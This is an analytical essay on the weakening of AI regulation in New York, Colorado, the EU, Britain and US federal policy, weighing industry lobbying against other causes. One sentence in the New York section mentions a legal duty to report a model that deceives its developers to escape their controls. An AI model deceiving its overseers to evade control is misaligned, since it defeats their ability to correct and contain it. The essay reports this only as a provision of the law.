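The June bill kept its most demanding rule, which banned developers from releasing a frontier model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model committing serious crimes without meaningful human involvement. Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) if the theft showed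 that the risk of critical harm had increased.

Opponents then turned to Governor Kathy Hochul. A New York governor can hold a bill until the end of the year and sign it on condition that legislators later pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. The two sides negotiate these in private, according to San Francisco Public Press.

NetChoice asked for a veto of New York's RAISE Act on 17 June. The American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in New York that year and spent over $100,000 on digital ads against the act and other state bills. Transformer found that the group's Google ads against the act appeared more than six million times by October. Alphabet and Meta focused their lobbying in the state on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation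 Lobbying* (2025).

On 9 December, Hochul sent legislators a draft that crossed out the entire bill and replaced it with a near-exact copy of SB 53, California's lighter law on frontier models. The table compares the June bill, this draft and the final law. Its account of the draft comes from Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* and Dayen's article in *The American Prospect*.

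| Provision | Bill passed in June 2025 | Hochul's draft, December 2025 | Amended law, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing power for training | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Safety plan | Must describe protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk | Must describe the developer's general approach | Must describe in detail how the developer handles the risk |
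| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it shows increased risk | Reportable only after death or injury | Reportable only after death or injury |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's output | Covered if computing costs exceed $5 million | No special rule | No special rule |

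Legislators agreed to most of the rewrite before Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. She signed the amendment in March. The legislators had won back the 72-hour deadline and higher fines for repeat violations, and gained a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can add reporting rules. Gounardes told City & State that the result was "the strongest law in the country" (*Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*, 2025).

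Parts of the amended law are stricter than the June bill. The threshold for a catastrophe fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, and large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape their controls if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, even if nobody has been hurt.

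Enforcement became weaker in ways the press largely overlooked. Under the June bill, the attorney general could ask a court to order a developer to stop breaking the law, but the violations section of the New York State Senate's amended text provides only for fines, and only for developers with over $500 million in revenue. A start-up that spent $200 million on training but earned almost nothing would still have to publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents, but would face no fine under that section for failing to. The amendment also delayed the start date by about nine months, to 1 January 2027.

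### How well do the requests match the changes?

Industry groups had publicly asked for the biggest changes. NetChoice's *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (Hedger, 2025) said that terms such as "unreasonable risk" were too vague for developers to follow, and the ban that depended on that term was removed. Julie Samuels, head of the trade group Tech:NYC, asked Hochul and the sponsors to adopt California's framework in a statement quoted in Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025). Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that AI companies had been pressing for the same thing. When Hochul signed the bill, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed its alignment with California.

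But Hochul may have had other reasons. People who had seen the draft told Lapowsky that it went further than Tech:NYC wanted and that the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. If so, Hochul was either listening to someone else or had decided on her own that California's text was better.

Political donations do not clearly explain the choice either, because both sides raised money for Hochul. Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, a donor to Leading the Future, held fundraisers for the governor's re-election campaign. Bores co-hosted one that raised nearly $250,000. Sources suggested to Dayen that Hochul had delayed the decision in order to collect donations from both sides. Hochul's spokesperson said donations have no effect on government decisions.

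One person who had seen the draft guessed that Leading the Future's super PAC had "scared" Hochul. The network had already named Bores as a target, so that threat could have influenced her. But its first recorded spending against him came the day after Hochul sent the draft, too late for the ads to have prompted the rewrite.

In her signing memo, Hochul gave a different reason, that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). NetChoice made a similar complaint, but the governor's lawyers could have reached the same view on their own. Hochul also said the law created a "unified benchmark" with California while the federal government did nothing, according to Government Technology.

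Consistency between states is a reasonable goal. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) argues that matching California's law spared developers much of the extra burden that supporters of federal preemption had predicted. A governor who wanted to protect state laws from Congress and the president might have chosen California's text for that reason alone. The paper also notes that many people saw the change as a concession to the industry.

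Even if Hochul wanted consistency with California, industry could still have influenced New York's law, because companies had already helped to shape the California text she copied. San Francisco Public Press reported that, after technology lobbyists objected to earlier versions of California's bill, late amendments cut fines, removed outside audits and limited reports of stolen model weights to cases involving death or injury. Hochul could therefore have adopted the industry's preferred wording without meaning to do the industry a favour.

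*Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes New York's rewrite as an example of the "Sacramento effect", in which California makes rules for the whole country. Thierer had warned Congress about this influence, but in New York part of the industry asked for it because California's rules were lighter.

Industry pressure probably helped weaken the RAISE Act, and it may have been the deciding factor in the change to its ban on releasing dangerous models. Gounardes said that venture capitalists had put "a lot of pressure" on the negotiations, and that Hochul's office would not give up California's approach. No published message or testimony shows why Hochul chose that approach.

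### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's 2024 law covered automated decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home, and had little to do with frontier models. Companies that built or used "high-risk" systems for these decisions would have had to assess the risks and try to prevent discrimination. The law's critics were therefore a much broader group than AI developers.

Colorado's AI Act never took effect. Legislators narrowed it under industry pressure before passing it, according to CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026), a review of the state's AI bills. In August 2025 they postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Governor Jared Polis then set up a working group of consumer groups, hospitals, school districts, small businesses, large technology companies and venture capitalists. In March 2026 the group unanimously proposed replacing the law. Polis signed the replacement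 on 14 May, and most of the new duties begin on 1 January 2027.

Colorado's old law was meant to prevent discrimination before it happened, while the working group's proposal relied more on telling people about decisions and letting them object. A company would have to disclose that it was using an automated system, explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days, correct wrong data and offer human review. The final bill also dropped the old law's bias audit requirement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026).

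Suppose a hiring program unfairly rejects older applicants. The old approach would have required the employer to look for that pattern. Under the new one, each rejected applicant can ask for a review but may never learn that the program treats other older applicants the same way.

Colorado's new law weakens the state's AI rules because it removes major duties on companies to prevent harm, although it gives people useful rights when a company uses AI to make a decision about them. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) instead presents the law as a shift of attention from the technology to its effects.

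The replacement broadly matches what the industry asked for, since it removed requirements that the industry had spent two years lobbying against. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, says that the new law was meant to answer criticism of the old one's broad scope, cost and uncertainty. However, Governor Polis had also been urging legislators to revise the law for two years, since well before Leading the Future existed or Trump signed the order against state AI laws. His stated reason was that the replacement would boost "innovation and entrepreneurship", according to MLex's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs legislation amending state's AI law* (2026).

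The working group's unanimous vote is hard to interpret because its consumer groups may have thought the new approach was better or accepted it for fear of getting nothing. Robert Rodriguez, the 2024 law's main author, also sponsored its replacement, which suggests that even the law's supporters no longer expected it to survive unchanged.

xAI's lawsuit added pressure at the end. The company sued over the old law in April 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement, as Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports. The working group had published its proposal in March, so the lawsuit cannot explain the new law's basic design. It may have made legislators more willing to pass it, and they left out a provision on diversity that the Justice Department had challenged.

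Companies kept asking for changes while the Colorado attorney general's office wrote the detailed rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce acknowledged "constructive revisions" that responded to comments from September. This is unusually direct evidence that comments changed the text, though others had commented too. The Chamber also wanted at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and the January start date was still in place in late November, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

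The industry probably influenced the content of the new law. But given Polis's long-standing objections, Colorado would probably have changed its law even without the record political spending of 2025 and 2026.

### The EU's digital omnibus

The EU's AI Act also has rules for high-risk systems. These were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying both dates as part of the digital omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws. The rules would start once technical standards and other guidance were ready, but no later than December 2027 for the first group and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

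The Commission also proposed ending companies' duty to make sure their staff understood the AI they used. A company that decided its own system was exempt from the high-risk rules would no longer have to list it in a public database. In May 2026 the EU institutions reached a political agreement to delay the AI Act. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists this agreement among the developments that led Colorado to reconsider its own law.

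In July 2025 the leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly refused within days, but four months later it proposed a delay of up to 16 months for systems like those used in hiring. This looks like a partial success for the companies. Their request also shows that European manufacturers and banks wanted lighter rules, so the pressure did not come only from American AI companies.

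The same companies wanted to pause the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, but the rules took effect on schedule in August 2025. Developers must document their models, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. For the most capable models, they must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. The EU therefore kept binding rules for frontier models, while the US Congress had passed none.

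Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on the EU, put the technology industry's annual spending on EU lobbying at €151 million in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023. These figures come from the EU's transparency register and, like the American totals, do not show how much of the spending concerned AI rules.

The Commission's official reason for the delay was that Europe's standards bodies had missed their 2025 deadline for producing detailed technical standards for complying with the law. Without these standards, a company might have had to redesign a product twice, first to follow its own reading of the law and then to follow the standard. This reason would have applied even without lobbying, but it does not explain why the Commission also wanted to drop the duties on staff training and registration.

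Those cuts fit the Commission's wider effort to make European companies more competitive. That effort grew after Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, criticised the burden of EU rules in a 2024 report. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for "simplification", then openly advocated deregulation in October 2025, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Big AI's control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat* (2026). Industry lobbying may have encouraged this agenda, but weak economic growth gave the Commission a separate reason to adopt it.

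The US government also pressed for changes. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American technology companies. Days after the Commission published the omnibus, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in EU digital rules. This pressure is hard to separate from lobbying, because American companies had complained to their own government about EU rules. But it focused mainly on other digital laws, and the rules that matter most to American AI developers, those for general-purpose models, stayed in place.

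The late standards would probably have caused some delay even without an industry campaign. Industry pressure may have lengthened the delay and contributed to the other cuts, but the evidence for this is weaker than in New York.

### Changes made after the vote

In all three cases, legislators had already passed a law in public when a governor or the European Commission reopened it. Hochul negotiated in private, Polis handed the problem to a working group, and the Commission put the delay into a long package of technical amendments. Companies have an advantage at this stage because they can pay lawyers to follow every draft, while most voters assume the matter is settled. Colorado fits this pattern least because its legislature passed the replacement openly, with bipartisan support.

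Culpepper's theory of quiet politics would predict this. The moratorium in Congress became a national controversy and failed, while far fewer people heard about New York's chapter amendments.

After journalists revealed Hochul's draft of the RAISE Act, legislators restored the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which was easy to understand, and presented it as a victory. They did not restore the rule's broader definition of a safety incident, which was harder to understand and would have covered some thefts of model weights before anyone was hurt.

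## What other causes could explain the retreat?

AI rules might have weakened from 2025 even if no AI company had lobbied. Republicans had won an election on a platform that promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, officials feared losing a race with China, and governments wanted the investment that AI was bringing. Industry influence also included technology investors holding White House posts and company leaders being able to phone the president, so these are not alternative explanations.

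### The promise to repeal Biden's order

In December 2023, according to The Washington Times (2024), Trump promised at a rally in Iowa to cancel Biden's AI order, which Biden had signed only weeks earlier. The Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI* reports that he justified the promise by claiming that the homeland security secretary had used AI to censor political speech, and that he pledged to ban such censorship "on day one".

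In its platform of 8 July 2024, the Republican Party (2024) promised to repeal an order that "hinders AI Innovation" and imposes "Radical Leftwing ideas". The platform's only other sentence on AI supports development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The party also promised to cut regulation across the economy, so a Republican president had a reason to loosen AI rules even without hearing from anyone in the industry.

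Trump kept the promise, along with many others, on the first day of his new term. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which revoked Biden's AI order, begins its statement of purpose with diversity programmes and border policy. Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, had been vice-president when Biden signed the AI order and would very probably have kept it. The election result therefore explains the repeal better than any other cause explains any other step in the retreat.

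In a statement quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order*, Adam Thierer of R Street partly blamed Biden, saying that acting without Congress had "quickly politicized this issue" and ended the momentum towards a bipartisan law. An executive order is easier to repeal than a law. But Congress had not passed a general AI law before the order, so it is doubtful that it would have passed one if Biden had held back.

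The change of government explains much less of what followed. The platform's two sentences on AI don't mention state laws, and Republican governors and senators helped defeat the moratorium on those laws. Democratic governors weakened the laws in New York and Colorado, and the European Commission does not answer to American voters. Trump, who repealed Biden's order, also brought back some federal oversight in June 2026.

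### Did AI investors shape the promise?

The AI industry super PAC Leading the Future launched seven months after Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI, but AI investors had given money to Trump before the election. Their donations could have contributed to the repeal if they came early enough to affect his promise to repeal the order.

The industry did complain early. TIME reports that the trade group TechNet and several think tanks had attacked Biden's order since its introduction. In December 2023, the month of the Iowa rally, Ben Horowitz criticised attempts to regulate "math, FLOPs and R&D". (FLOPs measure computing work. Biden's order used them to decide which models it covered.) He said his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, would support "like-minded candidates" and oppose those who wanted to "kill America's advanced technological future".

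Most of the known money came after the Iowa promise. In June 2024, six months after that promise and a month before the platform, David Sacks, then a venture capitalist, hosted a San Francisco fundraiser for Trump that raised $12 million, according to Fortune (2024). Trump said on a podcast that month that the "tech guys" had given $12 million and had "never been into doing that". It was a large sum for one evening, but it equals only about 4 per cent of the $285 million that Trump's campaign had at the start of July.

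Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump about a week after the Republican platform came out. Axios' *Tech's billionaires warm to Trump* (2024) reports that both planned to donate and thought Biden's policies on AI and cryptocurrency favoured large companies over start-ups. In Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024), Andreessen warned that Biden's order would create "an OPEC of AI", a cartel like that of the oil-exporting countries.

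This order of events suggests that the promise attracted the donors, not the other way round. The donors also cared about other things. Fortune (2024) reports that by October Horowitz planned a "significant" donation to Harris too, as a personal friend. Someone who thought the AI order was the main issue in the election would probably not have helped the candidate most likely to keep it.

Donations can still give a politician a reason to keep a promise. Trump has dropped other positions, and nobody knows whether he would have kept this promise without the investors' support. But keeping it carried little political risk, because few voters would have defended Biden's order. The leading AI companies had little need to spend money to get the order repealed, since most had agreed in May 2024 to share safety test information with governments voluntarily.

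The investors probably had more influence over what replaced Biden's order. In Iowa, Trump had objected to censorship. By July the platform also said the order held back innovation, which was the industry's complaint. The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024) describes a draft replacement that called for an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations" and for "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models. Employees of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank run by former Trump officials, had worked on the draft, though the institute said it was not its official position.

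Trump's order of 23 January 2025 began with a review of earlier AI policies, as the draft had proposed. The Post notes that the draft's plans for military AI would have helped companies such as Anduril, Palantir and Scale, whose executives had close ties to Republicans. However, it does not report that any company wrote the draft. The link between the investors and the new policy is therefore plausible, but no document proves it.

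### The race with China

Many American officials believe that the country that leads in AI will gain a lasting military and economic advantage. If they also believe safety rules would slow American companies, they have a reason to oppose the rules even without donations.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and summarises it as "win first, tidy up later". In this view, the risks of unregulated AI are temporary and the benefits of leading are permanent. Reasonable people can normally disagree about whether the benefits of requiring an audit outweigh the costs, but once officials treat the question as a matter of national survival, a legislator who supports the audit can look unpatriotic.

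According to Abiri, the argument works only if three things are true:

- A lead gained by moving faster will last.
- Regulation slows companies down substantially.
- A country that races ahead without safeguards is safer overall.

Abiri rejects all three. On the first, the article reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months, so a lead gained by giving up safeguards would soon disappear. This is a good objection to the idea of a permanent lead, but an official could conclude from the same figures that, with a gap of only 2 per cent, even a short delay might lose the lead.

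The second premise needs more evidence than officials usually ask for. If a hypothetical law added two weeks of testing before each release, the developer could work on the next model during those two weeks, so the schedule would move back by about two weeks once, not by two weeks for every model. A rule that took engineers away from research could cause a much longer delay. The race argument therefore depends on the kind of rule, but politicians often apply it to regulation in general.

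Some officials clearly believed the United States was in an AI race with China before companies told them so. Ritchie and colleagues describe how the first Trump administration tightened restrictions on Huawei and other Chinese technology companies between 2018 and 2020. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, a commission that Congress had set up warned that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and recommended caution about regulation. But one of the commission's two leaders was Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, so the industry had some involvement even then.

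Companies had also used the argument about competition with China before. Abiri quotes notes that Mark Zuckerberg prepared for a 2018 Senate hearing, which warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2025 OpenAI and Google used the same argument to ask for relief from state AI laws. This suggests that companies adapt an existing fear to suit their current needs.

Abiri claims that companies and officials use the race argument "strategically", but most of the evidence is public statements, which cannot show who persuaded whom. The article's examples also show that fear of China does not always lead to lighter rules. In his farewell address, Biden called for safeguards while insisting that America must lead. Anthropic also wanted to maintain American dominance, but asked the government to build the capacity to test powerful models.

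China's leaders face no American-style lobbying or election spending, yet in July 2023 the government dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI. Abiri cites scholars who think competition with the United States was a reason. If they are right, rivalry can weaken AI rules without super PACs. But China did not abandon regulation, since companies still had to register their algorithms and undergo security assessments. Abiri also warns that outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives from public statements.

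The best evidence that American officials truly feared China is that they acted on the fear even when doing so hurt American companies. The Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed officials in January 2025 with its R1 model. In April the Trump administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which Nvidia said would cost it $5.5 billion, according to Fortune (2025). Officials who were only repeating the industry's arguments would not have imposed that cost.

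The fear of falling behind China was therefore largely independent of the industry, but the conclusion that safety rules were the problem was less independent. Companies and think tanks supplied much of the argument that state laws would slow American developers down. Voters were not demanding that safety be traded for speed. In a June 2024 poll for the AI Policy Institute, reported by TIME, 75 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to racing for extremely powerful AI. The moratorium also failed in 2025 despite the China argument, so that argument was not enough to decide the matter by itself.

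### An economy that depends on AI

Governments may protect an industry because they need its investment. The political scientist Charles Lindblom made the classic argument in *Politics and Markets* (1977), and scholars now call this kind of influence structural power. Politicians need jobs and growth to stay in office, but in a market economy private companies decide how much to invest and where. Politicians therefore avoid rules they expect to discourage investment, even when no company lobbies or threatens them.

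The United States had good reason to worry about AI investment in 2025. In September, the economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in software and information-processing equipment made up about 4 per cent of the US economy but accounted for 92 per cent of its growth in the first half of the year. Congress debated the moratorium during those months. In January 2026, Bloomberg's *Nvidia Fuels Tech’s $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) described AI as an engine of US economic growth.

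Furman's 92 per cent overstates how much the economy depended on AI. The figure includes ordinary software and computers, and American companies import much of their equipment. Imports add nothing to domestic output. Furman also thought that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries make up perhaps half of the lost growth. But a president who sees that growth comes mainly from one kind of investment is unlikely to wait for a better estimate before protecting it.

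Structural power can explain some things that lobbying explains badly. It affects both parties and many countries, so it fits with Democratic governors being cautious about regulating AI and with the EU's turn towards competitiveness. It also fits with the industry's small lobbying budgets, since companies have less need to pay for officials' attention if officials already want to please them.

In practice, structural power and lobbying are hard to separate. Officials seldom know which rules would drive investment away, so they rely partly on warnings from companies, which can exaggerate the danger even when they are sincere. Abiri cites reports from May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if its rules were too strict. In its 2025 submission on the Action Plan, Anthropic warned that American developers might have to "relocate overseas" if they could not get enough energy.

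Dependence on the industry also cannot explain why governments sometimes act against it. Nvidia was among the most valuable companies in the world when the administration restricted its sales in April 2025. The economy still depended on AI in June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models out of public use. Structural power makes officials reluctant to regulate, but other pressures can overcome that reluctance.

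### Investors in government

Several people who made AI policy in 2025 came from the technology industry. Sacks, who had raised money for Trump, became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sriram Krishnan, another AI adviser, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had worked for the investor Peter Thiel, served in the first Trump administration, and then become an executive at the AI company Scale.

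Sacks's appointment followed an open campaign to bring technical experts from the industry into government. In June 2024 Trump appeared on *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks hosts with three other investors. After the interview, co-host Chamath Palihapitiya said that if Trump could "build a cabinet with those people", there was "a real shot that you could change it". A year later the podcast co-hosted the event where Trump presented the AI Action Plan. Fortune (2025) described the plan as the product of an agenda that "started coalescing on the podcasts of Silicon Valley billionaires".

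Some of these officials also had money at stake. Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* reports that Sacks had sold holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but that he and the investment firm Craft Ventures still controlled more than 400 investments in AI-related companies. "AI-related" is a broad label, and an investor can oppose regulation out of conviction. Sacks's views and investments both gave him reason to oppose regulation, so outsiders cannot tell which mattered more.

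Sacks left the post in March 2026 after reaching the 130-day limit for temporary government employees, according to The Daily Signal, but stayed on as co-chair of the president's council of science advisers. Taylor (2026) found in *White House Announces PCAST Members* that almost all of the council's first 13 members were current or former heads of large technology companies and hardly any were university scientists. Sacks still had access to Trump after leaving the post. Two months later, Trump postponed an order on frontier models, reportedly after calls from Sacks and others.

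One objection is that presidents choose advisers who already agree with them. Trump wanted to deregulate and could have found people outside the industry to do it. But a politician's own views can be hard to separate from those of friends in the industry, as they are with Vice-President JD Vance. Fortune (2024) reported before the election that ties to Silicon Valley figures who wanted to limit regulation had partly shaped Vance's views on AI. If those figures had persuaded him years earlier, the industry's influence would now look like his own opinion.

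### How Nvidia regained its sales to China

The reversal of the limits on Nvidia's chip sales is the clearest case of access to the president changing a federal decision. Nvidia spent little on lobbying, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, dealt with the president in person.

Money alone did not win Trump over. Huang had a $1 million seat at a dinner with him just before the April 2025 restrictions, which Windows Central says "didn't make a difference". Huang then spent months trying to change Trump's mind, travelling with him and courting White House officials who favoured global business, according to OODA Loop's *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang Persuaded Trump to Sell A.I. Chips to China*. In July the administration agreed to let H20 sales resume. Huang visited the White House on 6 August, and Gizmodo reports that the Commerce Department issued the first licences two days later. Nvidia and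 its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue.

The next decision was about the H200, a more powerful chip. Huang met Trump on 3 December 2025 and talked about export controls, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Huang Unsure Whether China Would Accept H200 Chips* (2025). Later that month, the administration allowed sales to approved Chinese customers.

A year later Huang described the negotiations under oath to members of two House committees. Trump had first asked for 50 per cent of the proceeds, Huang had suggested 15, and they had settled on 25 (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). On every $1 billion of sales, the difference between 50 and 25 per cent was worth $250 million to Nvidia, about 50 times what the company spent on federal lobbying in 2025. By November 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale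 of nearly 580,000 H200s.

The testimony also shows why disclosure reports miss this kind of influence. *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang spoke to Trump a handful of times in a year, usually by telephone and alone. Huang could not recall whether he had deleted messages with Trump or Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Nvidia also gave $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom after someone in the White House asked for support. Huang said the request did not come from Trump, but he did not know who made it. The gift was about five times Nvidia's 2025 lobbying budget, but nothing in the testimony links it to the chip decisions.

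The public still has only part of the story behind Nvidia's chip sales to China. Huang's interview lasted nearly 12 hours, according to Ruwitch (2026) in *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times when questioned*. His account of the bargaining is good evidence about the price of the deal, but weaker evidence about why Trump allowed the sales. Trump saw them as an "opportunity for the United States", in Huang's words, and the government stood to collect a quarter of the money. Trade diplomacy also mattered, since AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes the licensing arrangement as negotiated by Washington and Beijing.

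Even so, Huang's access probably affected the decision itself. The administration had imposed the April 2025 limits on the H20 itself, so lifting them was not part of a plan to reverse Biden's work. The rules that barred the more powerful H200 dated from Biden's presidency, but Trump had kept them for most of 2025. Fear of China was a reason to keep both sets of limits, and much of Trump's party favoured keeping them. In December 2026 two Republican committee chairmen were still calling for a law on export controls before the end of the year, in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). Huang did offer an argument that fitted the rivalry with China, which EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) summarises as a warning that restrictions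 could help Huawei build a protected market. Anthropic's Dario Amodei disagreed and opposed the sales, so the decision was a victory for one company rather than for the whole AI industry.

Influence that depends on one person can also disappear quickly. Huang resigned in November 2026 over an affair with a former executive of a company under investigation for chip smuggling. Within days the government issued new export rules and Nvidia stopped selling H200s in China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Huang's absence may have made the stricter rules easier to adopt, but the smuggling allegations were a separate reason to adopt them. Trump then helped Huang return as chief executive after 11 days.

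### Britain's missing AI law

Britain has no super PACs, yet Ritchie and colleagues found that its promised law on frontier AI had still not appeared in 2025. The party that had promised the law came to power in 2024, whereas that year's American election brought in a deregulating president. Frontier AI regulation can therefore stall without such a president.

British governments had preferred light rules for years. In 2018 a House of Lords committee judged existing regulation sufficient for AI. Boris Johnson's government later looked for economic benefits from Brexit and adopted what it called a "pro-innovation" approach, with a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower". It wanted to regulate how people used AI rather than the technology itself. These choices came before ChatGPT, so the AI lobbying boom that followed its release cannot explain them.

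The British case fits the theory of structural power fairly well. Ritchie and colleagues point out that Britain has neither America's direct influence over AI companies nor the EU's power to shape markets. A country in that position has more to lose if a developer invests elsewhere. Britain's new government published a plan for AI growth in January 2025, when the promised law had still not appeared.

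But Britain retreated less than the United States. It delayed a new law, whereas Trump repealed an existing order and tried to stop the states from making their own rules. New laws are often late for ordinary reasons, such as a crowded parliamentary timetable. Companies also lobby British ministers, and a government that wants good relations with Washington may hesitate to regulate American companies. The British case therefore shows that economic hopes could be enough to delay regulation, but not that they caused this delay.

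### Which causes are independent of the industry?

A cause competes with industry influence as an explanation if it would have weakened the rules even without that influence. Other causes are steps through which the industry's influence took effect. If a company persuades an adviser who then persuades the president, for example, crediting the adviser instead of the company wrongly implies that the industry did nothing.

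| Cause | What it could do without the industry | Where the industry's influence enters |
|---|---|---|
| Change of government | Repeal Biden's order | Investors and advisers help to shape the replacement |
| Rivalry with China | Make officials fear any delay | Companies argue that safety rules would cause one |
| Economic dependence | Make officials reluctant to regulate | Companies say which rules would drive investment away |
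| Investors in government | Little, since these officials come from the industry | They bring its ideas, contacts and sometimes its financial interests |
| Access to the president | Nothing | Company leaders make requests in person |

The causes of the December 2025 order against state AI laws are harder to separate than those of the repeal of Biden's order. Sacks and Trump both wanted the order and thought that state laws would hurt America in the race with China. Bloomberg's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) reports that technology executives and the lobbyist Bruce Mehlman met Trump and Lutnick at the White House the day before Trump signed it, and pressed for more exports of AI chips. The industry had less influence on the order than it seems if Sacks would have opposed state laws without his career in technology investment. But if that career formed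 his views, the industry influenced the order even if no lobbyist ever mentioned it.

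## Did the evidence about AI risk change, and did governments respond to it?

Evidence that frontier models could be dangerous grew during 2025 while the United States loosened its AI rules, so a fall in risk cannot explain the retreat. In 2026 the evidence grew faster. This time the federal government responded, even though the industry was spending record sums on lobbying and elections, but its response was narrow, mostly voluntary and partly secret.

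### Did the risks come to look smaller?

Sceptics of AI risk had reasonable evidence in 2024. Many researchers had warned that AI-generated fakes would disrupt that year's elections, but in December Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation on elections, politics and social issues that its fact-checkers had identified. Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure, but few researchers concluded that AI fakes had decided a national election.

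Fears about biological weapons had also gone beyond the evidence. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), researchers at the think tank RAND asked teams to plan an attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet. They found no significant difference between the plans. OpenAI ran a similar experiment with 50 biologists and 50 students, and found that access to its GPT-4 model improved their answers slightly at most, and that the improvement could have been due to chance.

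Some people also thought that progress was slowing. In August 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many users, David Sacks wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", because the leading models had stayed close in ability and none had pulled far ahead by improving itself. This is the clearest case of a senior official arguing that the danger looked smaller. But he wrote this after Trump had revoked Biden's order, the Senate had voted on the moratorium and the White House had published its Action Plan.

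The reassuring studies on biology went out of date quickly because they tested models from 2023. The first full International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025, nine days after Trump revoked Biden's order. About 100 experts wrote it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It described tests related to biological weapons in which evaluators preferred a newer OpenAI model's plans to those of experts with doctorates 72 per cent of the time. It also set out an "evidence dilemma" for officials, who may impose rules that turn out to be unnecessary if they act early, or leave the public unprotected if they wait for proof.

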